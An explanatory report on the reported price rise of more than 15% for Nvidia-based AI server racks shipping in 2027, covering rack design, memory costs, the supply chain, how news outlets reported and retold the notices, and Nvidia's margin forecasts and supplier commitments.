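# The 2027 price increase on Nvidia AI servers

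## What an Nvidia AI server is and who sells it

In August 2026, the companies that build Nvidia-based servers under contract told some of the largest data-centre operators, including Microsoft, Google and Oracle, that prices were going up, in many cases by more than 15%. Prices will rise mainly because the cost of memory chips has soared, starting with systems that ship early in 2027, according to unnamed sources cited in Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a story by Bloomberg reporters.

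A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. In an AI server, GPUs (graphics processing units) do most of that work. Nvidia first designed GPUs for video games, but they also suit the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia dominates the market for these chips. Its biggest customers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large data centres. They accounted for a little over half of the data-centre revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter to 26 July. Hyperscalers usually receive GPUs already installed in a rack, a cabinet that holds 72 GPUs and the processors, memory, networking, power supply and cooling they need.

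### Inside the rack

Two generations of rack are on sale, Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Grace Blackwell racks, the GB200 and the later GB300, pair Nvidia's Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor that assigns work to the GPUs, with its Blackwell GPU. The Vera Rubin rack, the VR200, pairs the newer Vera CPU with the Rubin GPU and began shipping in summer 2026. By mid-November CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius were receiving it, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of an Nvidia filing. Nvidia plans to keep shipping both generations, and the August notices cover both.

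*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes each module of the new design. A VR200 has 18 compute trays, flat metal drawers that slide in one above another. Two circuit boards sit towards the back of each tray, each with two GPUs, one CPU and the CPU's memory. The front half has eight network cards that link the rack to others in the building, four slots for flash drives, and modules for power, management and outside traffic. Nine more trays hold 36 switch chips, which connect every GPU to every other through about five thousand copper cables at the back. This connection uses NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed technology, and lets software treat the 72 GPUs as one very large processor. Power shelves convert the building's alternating current into 50-volt direct current, and coolant runs through metal plates on top of the chips.

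A Grace Blackwell rack has the same number of GPUs and CPUs as a Vera Rubin rack, in much the same layout. It has half as many switch chips, draws less power and uses fans for about 15% of the cooling in its compute trays. Those trays are full of delicate cables, which Nvidia replaced with plug-in connectors in Vera Rubin. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that this change cut the time needed to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes.

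Hyperscalers buy different versions of these servers. Most fit their own network, power and management modules to the GB300 and vary its local storage. They can customize the VR200 less, because any substitute module must match the shape of Nvidia's. Chu and colleagues still expect most hyperscalers to replace BlueField-4, an expensive Nvidia chip that handles outside traffic, with their own.

### What the memory does

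When someone asks a language model a question, the GPUs process the whole question at once, then generate the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, they read the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far so that they don't have to be recomputed. The speed of generation therefore depends more on how fast a GPU can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. The KV cache grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations in progress, so a rack spreads it over several kinds of memory.

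The fastest is HBM (high-bandwidth memory). It consists of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked beside the GPU in the same package. HBM holds the parameters and the part of the KV cache in use. Nvidia's current specification page lists 288 gigabytes (GB) of it for each Rubin GPU, at 19.2 terabytes (TB) per second. At that speed, the GPU could read all of it in 15 milliseconds. Nvidia had aimed for 22 TB per second, but in February Chu and colleagues expected memory makers to have trouble reaching that.

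Each CPU has its own DRAM, a low-power type called LPDDR5X. It has more capacity than the HBM but is far slower. A Vera CPU reads its memory at 1.2 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. At that rate, reading all 1.5 TB would take over a second. The CPU uses this memory to schedule work and move KV cache data. When a user pauses, or the model is waiting for a result from another program, the cache for that conversation can move from HBM to CPU memory and back again later. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical comparison with the GB300, also lists caching large datasets as a use for the extra capacity.

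On Vera boards, this memory comes in removable modules called SOCAMMs. Each CPU has eight modules of 128 or 192 GB, for a total of 1,024 to 1,536 GB. The price increases announced in August depend on the memory configuration as well as the chip generation.

Flash storage is slower than DRAM but keeps its contents when the power is off. The flash drives in the trays hold data that the GPUs do not need immediately, including KV cache that no longer fits in DRAM. Nvidia has also designed separate storage cabinets that hold only KV cache for very long texts, but these are not part of the rack.

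The table compares the three racks. The per-rack HBM totals are 72 times the figure for one GPU.

| | GB200 | GB300 | VR200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU packages | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| CPUs | 36 Grace | 36 Grace | 36 Vera |
| NVLink switch chips | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| HBM per GPU | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM per rack | 13.8 TB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |
| CPU memory per rack | roughly 18–22 TB | roughly 18–22 TB | 37–54 TB |
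| Power | 120–140 kW | 120–140 kW | 180–220 kW |

How much more HBM the new rack has than "Blackwell" depends on which Blackwell rack is meant. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* repeats Nvidia's statement that the new rack has 50% more HBM than its predecessor. That is true of the GB200, whose GPUs have 192 GB each according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*, but the GB300 has as much HBM as the VR200. CPU memory increased more, to 2.5 times the Blackwell amount according to Nvidia and three times according to Chu and colleagues, which is why the table gives a range. With the largest modules, a VR200 contains about 75 TB of HBM and CPU memory combined, compared with about 40 TB in a GB300. If every gigabyte of DRAM went up by the same number of dollars, the memory cost of a VR200 would rise by nearly twice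 as much as that of a GB300.

### From the chip factory to the data centre

Nvidia owns no chip factories. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia names TSMC and Samsung as the foundries that make its chips, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. At this stage, Nvidia agrees prices with these suppliers and they invoice it. A packaging step then joins the GPU chips to their HBM stacks, after which the two can only be bought together.

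Foxconn (the trading name of Hon Hai) and Wistron then mount most of the GPUs and CPUs on boards. In the Blackwell generation, many manufacturers bought finished boards from Nvidia, built them into trays and sold the trays to their own clients. For Vera Rubin, only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron have automated lines for the trays, and smaller firms can either order from one of the three or assemble by hand. The last step is to fit trays, switches, power and cooling into the rack and test it. Nvidia pays Foxconn and Wistron to assemble its products, and they also build systems for the data-centre operators.

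How much of the VR200 Nvidia sells in finished form is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, which draws on the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, reported that Nvidia intends to supply complete trays with the memory, networking and cooling installed. Those trays could make up about 90% of the cost of a server. The contract builder would provide only the rack, the power and cooling connections, and the management software.

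Nvidia's direct customers buy from it and include contract builders, brand-name server makers and some cloud companies. Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through one of them. When a hyperscaler is an indirect customer, Nvidia invoices the builder for boards or trays, and the builder invoices the hyperscaler for the whole rack. A cloud company can also buy from Nvidia directly and hire an outside firm to complete the build, in which case the builder's invoice may cover only the remaining parts and the labour. A 15% increase would add much more to an invoice for a whole rack than to one for assembly work. The August story is about server prices, which suggests that the increase applies to invoices for complete systems.

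Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of how much it sells through server builders. In the quarter to July, direct customers with headquarters in Taiwan, where Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are based, accounted for $27.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue, up from $8.9 billion a year earlier. The Taiwan figure leaves out American server makers that also buy from Nvidia and resell, because their purchases count as United States revenue.

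The builder sets the price of the rack but has little freedom in doing so. Tom's Hardware describes builders as struggling to hold a 10% margin on machines that cost millions. If a builder spends $90 on the inputs for a rack it sells for $100, a 15% rise in input costs adds $13.50, which is more than its $10 margin, so it has to pass most of the rise on. The builders sent the notices, but an increase this large almost certainly comes from higher prices further up the supply chain, for Nvidia's boards and trays or for parts the builders buy elsewhere.

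Nvidia buys the HBM, because it comes inside the GPU package. It also buys the SOCAMM modules for Vera, according to Chu and colleagues. The CPU memory on Grace boards has no sockets, so builders presumably received it as part of the board that Nvidia sold them. Nvidia's filing is consistent with this. By late July, the company had promised suppliers $279 billion, mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities. Operators varied the flash drives in the GB300, which suggests that they or their builders chose the supplier. The VR200 comes with storage worth about $1 million, according to a Tom's Hardware source, but it is unclear who pays the flash makers for it.

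AMD, the second-largest designer of such GPUs, buys the low-power DRAM for its rival Helios rack, but the companies that assemble the rack have to find another 55 TB or so of standard server DRAM themselves. Chu and colleagues argued in February that Nvidia's customers were better off, because Nvidia could use its size to get long-term agreements and the best prices, and so protect them from spikes in the cost of memory. The August notices show that this protection is limited, but not how much higher prices would have gone without it.

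### Costs, prices and dates

A bill of materials lists a product's parts and what each one cost. A small server with $6,000 of processors, $3,000 of memory and $1,000 of other parts has a $10,000 bill of materials, whatever the seller charges. Each company's costs include its suppliers' margins. Nvidia's bill of materials lists memory at the price Nvidia paid, while the builder's lists a tray whose price already includes Nvidia's margin on that memory. Two analysts can therefore both be right while giving very different figures for memory's share of the same rack's cost.

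Gross margin is the percentage of sales left after subtracting the cost of making what was sold. In the July quarter, Nvidia had sales of $96.2 billion and costs of $24.1 billion, for a gross margin of 75.0%. A product that costs *C* to make earns a gross margin of *m* when its price is *P* = *C* / (1 − *m*). At a 75% margin, the price is four times the cost.

When Nvidia's costs rise, the size of its price increase depends on whether it maintains its profit in dollars or its gross margin. Suppose a part costs Nvidia $25 and sells for $100, and more expensive memory adds $1 to that cost. If Nvidia charges $101, it recovers the extra dollar, but its gross margin falls from 75% to 74.3%. It has to charge $104 to keep the margin at 75%. Nvidia reported a margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October, so the margin had barely changed by then.

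Large buyers of memory mostly pay a contract price, which they agree with the memory maker for a period such as a quarter or a year. For early 2026, Chu and colleagues gave a market contract price of $10.63 per GB for low-power DRAM. At that price, the 1,536 GB beside one Vera CPU would cost about $16,300. They assumed that Nvidia paid $6.77 per GB, or about $10,400 for the same memory. The spot price is what a buyer pays for a single purchase on the day. At an invented spot price of $15 per GB, a company that ran 1,000 GB short would pay $15,000 for memory that would have cost $10,630 under a contract at $10.63. A rise in spot prices does not affect what a buyer pays under an existing contract until it is due for renewal.

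Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 ends on 31 January 2027. "Early next year", the starting date in the August story, could fall in either fiscal 2027 or fiscal 2028. The difference matters because Nvidia has revised its pricing for fiscal 2028 in response to rising costs, as *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November. Fiscal 2027 also has an extra week in its last quarter, which makes that quarter's sales look up to 8% larger than they would over the usual 13 weeks.

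### Why a dearer server need not mean a dearer GPU

Headlines about the August notices are easy to misread as news about the price of Nvidia's chips. The price of a rack alone doesn't show whether the GPUs or the other parts became more expensive. For example, if a rack sells for $3.6 million and its 72 GPUs account for $30,000 each, or $2.16 million together (again, invented round numbers), a 15% increase adds $540,000. That could come from a 37.5% rise in the price of everything else in the rack, with the GPUs still at $30,000, or from a 25% rise in the price of each GPU, to $37,500, with everything else unchanged.

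People often divide the price of a rack by 72 and call the result the price per GPU. In the example, that figure rises from $50,000 to $57,500 in both cases, even though the GPU's own price stays the same in one of them. More expensive HBM raises the cost of the GPU package itself, whereas more expensive SOCAMM modules or flash drives raise only the cost of the server around it. Nvidia has never confirmed a list price for its racks, which makes it harder for outsiders to separate the GPU's price from that of the rest of the server. Tom's Hardware's source says some of the quotes in circulation also leave out a proper warranty.

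In February, six months before the notices, Chu and colleagues estimated that a VR200 would cost about 45% more per GPU than a GB300. That gap is a difference between two products, and the VR200 is considerably faster. A hyperscaler that compares its 2026 invoice for a GB300 with its 2027 invoice for a VR200 will see this difference combined with the new increase.

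## The August 2026 reports of a rise above 15%

Bloomberg published its story, by Brody Ford and Ian King, on Saturday, 22 August 2026. In the copy that Fortune carried that afternoon, people "familiar with the process" said prices would rise by over 15% "in many cases" on systems shipped early in 2027. The sources asked for anonymity because the notices were not yet public. Nvidia did not reply to requests for comment.

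Ford and King name Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell only as examples of the affected systems, so the increase may reach other Nvidia servers too. They name Microsoft, Google and Oracle as examples of the operators that the contract builders serve. All three probably received notices, but Ford and King do not explicitly say so. The sources said the size of the increase depends on the chip generation and the memory configuration, but it was the reporters who attributed the increase to soaring memory costs. Their inference is reasonable, since labour or copper costs would not easily explain a price rise that varies with the memory in a server.

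### The second report

The Information, a subscription news site, published its own report that weekend. The page for its 24 August broadcast, in which its reporter Phoebe Liu discussed the story, gives the increase as "about 17%". Le Fil IA's *Les prix des puces IA Nvidia vont augmenter d'environ 17%* (2026), a French summary and translation of the article, gives more detail. Two people whose companies had heard from their server suppliers said that the prices of some flagship systems would rise by about 17%. The increases mainly apply to GB300 and VR200 systems due for delivery in 2027.

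Chinese and Korean summaries of the same article also report that the price of a Vera Rubin rack would rise from about $7 million to about $8 million. Le Fil IA does not include those prices, so they deserve less trust than the 17%, but they are consistent with the other figures. A rise from $7 million to $8 million is only 14%, but a 17% rise from $7 million gives $8.19 million, which rounds to $8 million. The French summary also includes an estimate that the increases would add at least $5 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. A gigawatt could run 5,000 VR200 racks at 200 kW each if nothing else in the building drew power, and an extra $1 million per rack comes to $5 billion.

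Estimates of the starting price differ, and $7 million is the lowest of three. Morgan Stanley put the same rack at $7.8 million, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, and Bernstein put it at $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. An invoice for $8 million would be about 14% above the lowest estimate but about 12% below Bernstein's.

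### How far the reports support each other

The two percentages are compatible. If some systems go up by about 17%, the increase may well exceed 15% in many cases. But Bloomberg's wording would also fit an increase of 40%, and neither figure is an average. If a builder earned equal revenue from ten configurations and raised the price of six by 17% and of four by 5%, both reports would be accurate, but the average increase would be 12.2%.

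Bloomberg cites "people familiar with the process", so it had at least two sources, who could work for a builder, an operator or Nvidia. The Information's two sources were closer to the notices because their companies had received them, though they may have heard the contents from a colleague. Both outlets could have spoken to the same two people, in which case the whole story depends on them.

The Information's article may have come out after Bloomberg's, when its reporters had already seen the news and called their contacts about it. Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026), which summarizes the Bloomberg story, has a time stamp equivalent to 19:20 UTC on 22 August. Le Fil IA's French summary of The Information's article is stamped 23:45 UTC the same day, though the article itself may be some hours older.

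Even so, the 17% probably came from separate reporting. The Information can't have copied it from the Bloomberg story, which has no figure that precise. Liu had also covered server prices before August. For The Information's *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*, she spoke to companies that sell server racks, which send such notices, and to executives at cloud providers, who receive them.

Two outlets can report separately and still rely on the same notice. If one large builder wrote to 20 customers, each outlet could have found a different recipient, and the two reports together would show only what that builder planned to charge. Alternatively, the "server makers" in The Information's report might be brand-name manufacturers that sell to smaller cloud companies, rather than the contract builders that serve hyperscalers. The outlets would then have found different notices, and the increase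 would be more widespread than either report alone shows.

Reuters could not immediately verify the Bloomberg story, according to The Standard's *Nvidia customers notified about AI related price hikes above 15pc*. This is weak evidence for or against the story, because Reuters had asked Nvidia for comment outside business hours on a weekend.

### What the reports leave out

Neither outlet published a notice or a price sheet. In the Novaknown article, Priscilla Li pointed out that the 15% came without a list price, standard configuration or customer contract, and without a breakdown of how much of the increase came from Nvidia's chips. Neither outlet named the builders or gave the date of the prices to which they applied the percentage.

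That date could change the answer a lot, because server prices were already rising. Liu wrote in her earlier article that demand for scarce memory chips and other components had pushed server prices up quickly, particularly over the preceding few months. For example, a rack that cost $6 million in January 2026 and $6.6 million in August (invented figures) will cost $7.02 million in 2027 if the notice's 17% is measured from the January price, or $7.72 million if it is measured from the August price. The lower figure is only 6% more than the August price.

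The configuration matters almost as much. Two VR200 racks with identical GPUs can differ by 18,432 GB of CPU memory, depending on the size of their SOCAMM modules. If that memory went up by $10 per GB, again an invented figure, the price of the rack with more memory would rise by about $184,000 more than the other's, or 2.6% of a $7 million price. If Nvidia also kept a 75% gross margin on the memory, the difference would be four times as large, or over 10% of the price. The price of one version could then rise by 17% while another's rose by less than 10%.

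It would also help to know who sent the notices, because a letter from Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron would affect far more of the market than one from a small assembler. Bloomberg's sources described companies that build for some of the largest operators, which makes those three the more likely senders.

Both reports define the affected systems by when they ship, not by when the customer ordered them. By 26 August Nvidia already had purchase orders for Vera Rubin from every major hyperscaler, as its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Many of the racks that ship in early 2027 will therefore belong to orders placed before the notices went out. Whether those customers pay more depends on their contracts, some of which may fix the price while others may require the customer to cover any rise in component costs. Neither report covers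 these terms, which could determine how much of the increase reaches invoices in the first few months.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

Bloomberg's headline, "Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%", does not say who notified the customers, and other outlets assumed it was Nvidia. Morganbesser (2026), in *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%*, a short item for the news site Semafor, presented the news as a statement by Nvidia, which had not yet commented. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* says in its first paragraph that Nvidia told the customers and in its second that the contract builders did. ThePrint's *Chip costs soaring, Nvidia notifies customers about 15% hike in server prices* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's text, which is correct, under a new headline that wrongly names Nvidia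 as the notifier.

*NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes More Than 15% Price Hikes* (2026), from the news desk of the market research firm TrendForce, also presents the increase as Nvidia's own move, across its whole "AI server ecosystem". This framing comes partly from Ford and King. In the analysis that follows their reporting, they treat the increase as Nvidia's failure to hold prices down or absorb its costs, and call it "this latest move".

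It matters who sent the notice because a server builder's notice covers the complete server, while a 15% rise in Nvidia's own prices would add less than 15% to the server's cost.

Some outlets also changed the figure. Novaknown and ThePrint dropped "more than" from their headlines, so a minimum of 15% became an increase of 15%. Outlook Business' *Nvidia customers have been notified of AI server price increases exceeding 15%* reports the increase in "some cases" instead of many. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin and Blackwell Server Prices Could Rise Up to 17%* merges the two reports into a range of 15% to 17%. Neither report supports 17% as a maximum, because Bloomberg's figure has no upper limit and The Information's is an approximate figure for some systems.

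The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) correctly attributes the warnings to the companies that assemble the servers, but it extends the increase to "every buyer", including the AI gigafactories, large data centres that the European Union plans to help pay for. Bloomberg had reported only on some of Nvidia's biggest customers. Smaller buyers may well face the same increase or a worse one, since they have less bargaining power, but this is a guess, and the sources did not say it.

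The Information titled its broadcast "Nvidia Chip Prices to Rise 17%", but the increase in its report applies to systems. The mistake is consequential because anyone who applied 17% to a GPU would be estimating a different increase from the one that server makers had described to their customers.

### After the notices

Server makers' notices often signal a price change before Nvidia announces it, according to Le Fil IA. This time Nvidia followed within four days, when Kress told investors on the August call that "executed price increases" would take effect in the quarter that begins in February 2027. That statement and the revised pricing that Shilov reported in November both fit the notices in timing and direction. They also lend the headlines that named Nvidia more support than they had when they were published.

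Kress's prepared remarks on the call do not confirm the 15% or the 17%. She gave no percentage, and Nvidia's price increases apply to what it charges its direct customers, who are often the server builders. A server's price can rise by a different percentage than Nvidia's prices, even if Nvidia is the only supplier that charges more. If Nvidia's trays account for 90% of what a builder spends on a server, and the builder keeps its own margin at the same percentage, Nvidia would have to raise its prices by about 19% for the server to cost 17% more.

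## What Nvidia has told investors about costs and prices

Each quarter, Nvidia publishes its results and discusses them on a call with stock analysts, where executives also forecast sales and gross margin. These statements are better evidence than remarks from unnamed sources, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. The forecasts can still be wrong, as Nvidia warns at the start of the call. Kress did not say on the August call how much Nvidia would raise its prices, but her margin forecasts allow rough estimates of the increase.

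### The margin forecast

Kress said Nvidia faced "extreme pricing conditions in memory", where prices had risen more than the company expected and were heading "even higher into next year". According to NVIDIA's transcript, she expected gross margin to fall from 75% in the July quarter to about 74% in the October quarter, then to a low of 71–72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027. She expected it to settle at 72–73% in fiscal 2028, as the "executed price increases" took effect in the quarter that begins in February.

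In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Kress and Huang aimed to hold margins steady in fiscal 2027, and they did so for the first half of the year. The table compares the August forecasts with the results, including those from Nvidia's two previous quarterly reports.

| Period | August forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to January 2026 | | 75.1% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | | 75.0% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | | 75.0% |
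| Quarter to October 2026 | 73.5–74.5% | 74.9% |
| Quarter to January 2027 | 71–72% | |
| Fiscal 2028 | 72–73% | |

Nvidia's margin barely moved while memory prices rose sharply, probably in part because a company records the cost of a part when it sells the finished product, not when it buys the part. In its July results, Nvidia (2026) reported inventories of $31.6 billion and a quarterly cost of sales of $24.1 billion. At that rate, the inventory would last almost four months, so memory that Nvidia bought in July might not affect its margin until November.

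A drop in margin from 75% to 71.5% would mean that costs take $28.50 of every $100 in sales instead of $25, an increase of 14%. If memory had made up a quarter of the original $25 (a share invented for illustration) and nothing else had changed, its price would have had to rise by 56%.

Kress also told investors that memory is scarce largely because companies are building so many AI data centres, so the demand that raises Nvidia's costs also raises its sales. The forecasts support her argument in dollar terms. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* calls the lower margin the only blemish in the August report, and calculates that Nvidia's forecast of 70% growth implies revenue of close to $700 billion in fiscal 2028. At a margin of 72.5%, that would leave a gross profit of about $500 billion, while Nvidia is on course for a little over $300 billion in fiscal 2027.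 Each percentage point of lost margin would still cost Nvidia about $7 billion a year on sales of that size.

### The November results

Huang resigned in November, so Kress presented the next results as both interim chief executive and finance chief. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.9% for the October quarter, or 74.8% with some acquisition costs included, as standard accounting rules require. Both figures were above the range she had forecast. On revenue of $115.8 billion, the difference between 74.9% and the forecast's 74% midpoint equals about $1 billion in gross profit.

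The mix of products probably doesn't explain the better result. Nvidia had expected Vera Rubin, which contains more memory than its predecessor, to bring in about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter. It brought in $20 billion, according to Shilov, or 19% of the $107.6 billion total. Nvidia may have paid less for memory than it had feared, or its stock of cheaper memory may have lasted longer than planned, in which case the higher costs are still to come.

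The January quarter will be a better test, because Kress expected the margin to reach its low of 71–72% then. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter, give or take 3%, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). At a 71.5% margin, its cost of sales would be about $37 billion, or $4.4 billion more than at the October margin. Nvidia would bear this extra cost itself if its prices stay the same until February.

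The November news on prices added little to what Kress had said in August. Shilov's report that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028 could refer to the increases she had already mentioned or to a further round. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to about 75%. Nvidia may have found more supply, but higher prices could also explain the change. Growth of 75% instead of 70% makes revenue only about 3% higher, so a further 3% rise in average prices would account for the whole revision even if Nvidia sold no extra GPUs.

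### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia's supply commitments are promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity. According to Fortune, they rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, $119 billion in April, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, nearly eight times the total a year earlier.

These sums are large even for Nvidia. If it sells $700 billion of products in fiscal 2028 at a 72.5% margin, its cost of sales that year will be about $190 billion, so $390 billion would cover roughly two such years. Kress said in August that the biggest parts of the commitments fall in the first three years. By November, the supply agreements ran to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala.

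Memory's share of the total is harder to determine. Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge* quotes Kress's written commentary on the July quarter, in which she described the rise from $119 billion to $279 billion as "primarily related to the procurement of memory". If "primarily" means more than half, memory accounts for over $80 billion of the increase. Her description does not cover what the earlier $119 billion was for.

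News reports went further. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives a figure for memory that equals the entire increase. The Korean news agency Yonhap's *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (2026) attributes the $279 billion mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and other memory suppliers, which would make memory at least $140 billion. Both may be right, but some of the money is for other things, since Nvidia's quarterly filing listed manufacturing facilities alongside memory.

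Nvidia has given even less detail for October. It said it would file its full quarterly report in "the coming weeks" instead of on the day of its results, Oreskovic reported. *Nvidia's (NASDAQ: NVDA) $390 Billion Memory Stockpile* (Scott, 2026) treats the whole sum as memory in its headline. "Stockpile" is also misleading, because Nvidia has agreed to buy these parts but does not yet have them. Shilov's larger total of $540 billion includes Nvidia's commitments to customers as well as suppliers, so it is even less useful as a measure of memory purchases.

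A commitment in dollars depends on price as well as quantity. If Nvidia agreed to buy a billion gigabytes of memory at $10 each, it would report a commitment of $10 billion. If the contract price then doubled, it would report $20 billion for the same amount of memory. Rising prices could explain some of the jump in the July quarter.

The effect on server prices depends on the same contract terms. Fixed-price contracts would protect Nvidia from further increases in 2027 but leave it overpaying if memory became cheaper. Under contracts that follow the market, Nvidia would have guaranteed supply, but the price it paid would still rise and fall. Kress gave no price terms on the August call, but she expected memory prices to keep rising into 2027 and to keep Nvidia's margin below 75%. This suggests that Nvidia had not locked in most of its memory at the old prices.

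Nvidia also announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix in the quarter to July. In its results, Nvidia described this as a technology partnership "to advance next-generation memory" and gave no quantity or price, so the results don't show that it contributed to the $160 billion rise in commitments that quarter. Work on future memory designs is unlikely to lower the cost of the memory in a rack that ships in early 2027. SK Hynix may have agreed to supply more of its current memory, in this deal or a separate contract, but the announcement is not evidence that it did.

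### Whether these are the builders' increases

Nvidia's price increases are probably a large part of what the builders announced. The builders buy directly from Nvidia, so they would have needed to know the new prices before warning the data-centre operators. Kress's use of "executed" suggests that Nvidia had already agreed the increases with customers, or at least issued them, by 26 August. The simplest account is that Nvidia told the builders, the builders told the operators, and some of the people involved told reporters.

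The dates roughly fit this account. Builders need time to assemble and test a rack, so trays that Nvidia sells at the new price from February would go into racks that ship some weeks later. Racks that ship in January would contain trays bought at the old price. "Early next year" could mean late February or March. But if the builders plan to charge more from 1 January, they must be raising prices ahead of Nvidia or passing on increases from other suppliers.

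*NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*, a review of the results by the analyst firm Futurum Group, discusses Nvidia's pricing power right after the server notices, as if the notices were an example of it. That is a reasonable reading, but Nvidia has not connected the two. On the August call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein said he assumed some of the 70% growth came from the price increase, and asked what had contributed to the higher outlook. Huang talked about demand and how much more Nvidia earns from each new generation, but did not mention the price increase.

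The answer would have helped show how much of the forecast growth depends on selling more units. If Nvidia's average price rose by 15%, it would need to sell 48% more units to increase revenue by 70%. If the price rose by 5%, it would need to sell 62% more.

### What a 15% increase would do to Nvidia's profit

In the earlier example, a product costs Nvidia 25 to make and sells for 100. A 15% increase, the minimum in Bloomberg's report, would raise the price to 115. If Nvidia's margin then settled at 72.5%, the middle of the forecast for fiscal 2028, the cost would be 27.5% of 115, or 31.6. The product would cost 6.6 more to make but sell for 15 more, so gross profit would rise by 8.4.

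The table compares this with other prices that Nvidia could charge after the same rise in cost.

| | Price | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| Price unchanged | 100 | 31.6 | 68.4 | 68.4% |
| Price rises by the extra cost | 106.6 | 31.6 | 75 | 70.3% |
| Price rises by 15% | 115 | 31.6 | 83.4 | 72.5% |
| Price rises enough to keep the margin | 126.5 | 31.6 | 94.9 | 75% |

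In the 15% case, the customer pays about $2.26 more for each extra dollar of Nvidia's cost. The margin still falls, because Nvidia used to charge $4 for each dollar of cost. Nvidia can therefore earn more profit on each unit at a lower margin.

The weak point of this calculation is the 15%, which comes from the builders' notices, not Nvidia. With a smaller price increase, the same margin implies a smaller rise in cost. At a price *P* and a margin of 72.5%, gross profit is 0.725 × *P*, which is more than the original 75 when *P* is above 103.4. So if Nvidia meets its forecast, it needs to raise its price by more than about 3.5% to make more on each unit than it did in July.

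The forecast for the January quarter provides a second check. If prices don't change before February, a margin of 71.5% means that the product will cost 28.5 on a price of 100 by then. At that cost, a 15% price increase would lift the margin to 75.2%, well above the forecast. For the margin to be 72.5% after a 15% increase, costs would have to rise by another 11%. If costs stayed at 28.5, a price increase of only 3.6% would produce the same 72.5% margin.

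Kress expected memory to become more expensive in 2027, so 3.6% is probably too low. But her forecasts fit a 6% price increase with slightly higher costs about as well as a 15% increase with much higher costs. They make an average increase of at least a few percent likely. They are consistent with the builders' figure but don't confirm it.

### Absorbing the cost or passing it on

Commentators disagree about who pays for the more expensive memory. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026), a Fox Business article, presents the new margin forecast as a reset after a period when Nvidia absorbed rising costs. Huang told the channel that the company had decided to "rip the band-aid off". Bloomberg's reporters took nearly the opposite view and treated the increase as a failure by Nvidia to absorb its costs. Futurum Group points out that pricing power can protect Nvidia's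 profitability.

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different periods. The clearest case of Nvidia absorbing a cost is the January quarter, when it expects its margin to fall by over three points before the new prices start. For the product in the example, gross profit would drop from 75 to 71.5. There is little evidence that Nvidia absorbed costs in the quarters before that, because its margin stayed within 0.2 points of 75%. It may have been paying more for new memory in those months, but the cost had not yet reduced its profits much.

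Nvidia expects to keep a smaller share of each sale from February than it did in July, so its margin absorbs part of the increase. In dollars, it absorbs nothing if its price rises by more than about 3.5%. If the price rises by 15%, Nvidia will be charging customers more than its extra cost. Passing on only that cost would put its margin at 70.3%, below the range it forecasts for fiscal 2028.

Nvidia could defend raising prices by more than its costs rose. Expensive memory ties up more cash while it sits in inventory, and a company with $390 billion of commitments could lose a lot if demand fell before it sold the products. A markup on memory compensates Nvidia for some of that risk, so some markup may be justified, but it is hard to judge how much.

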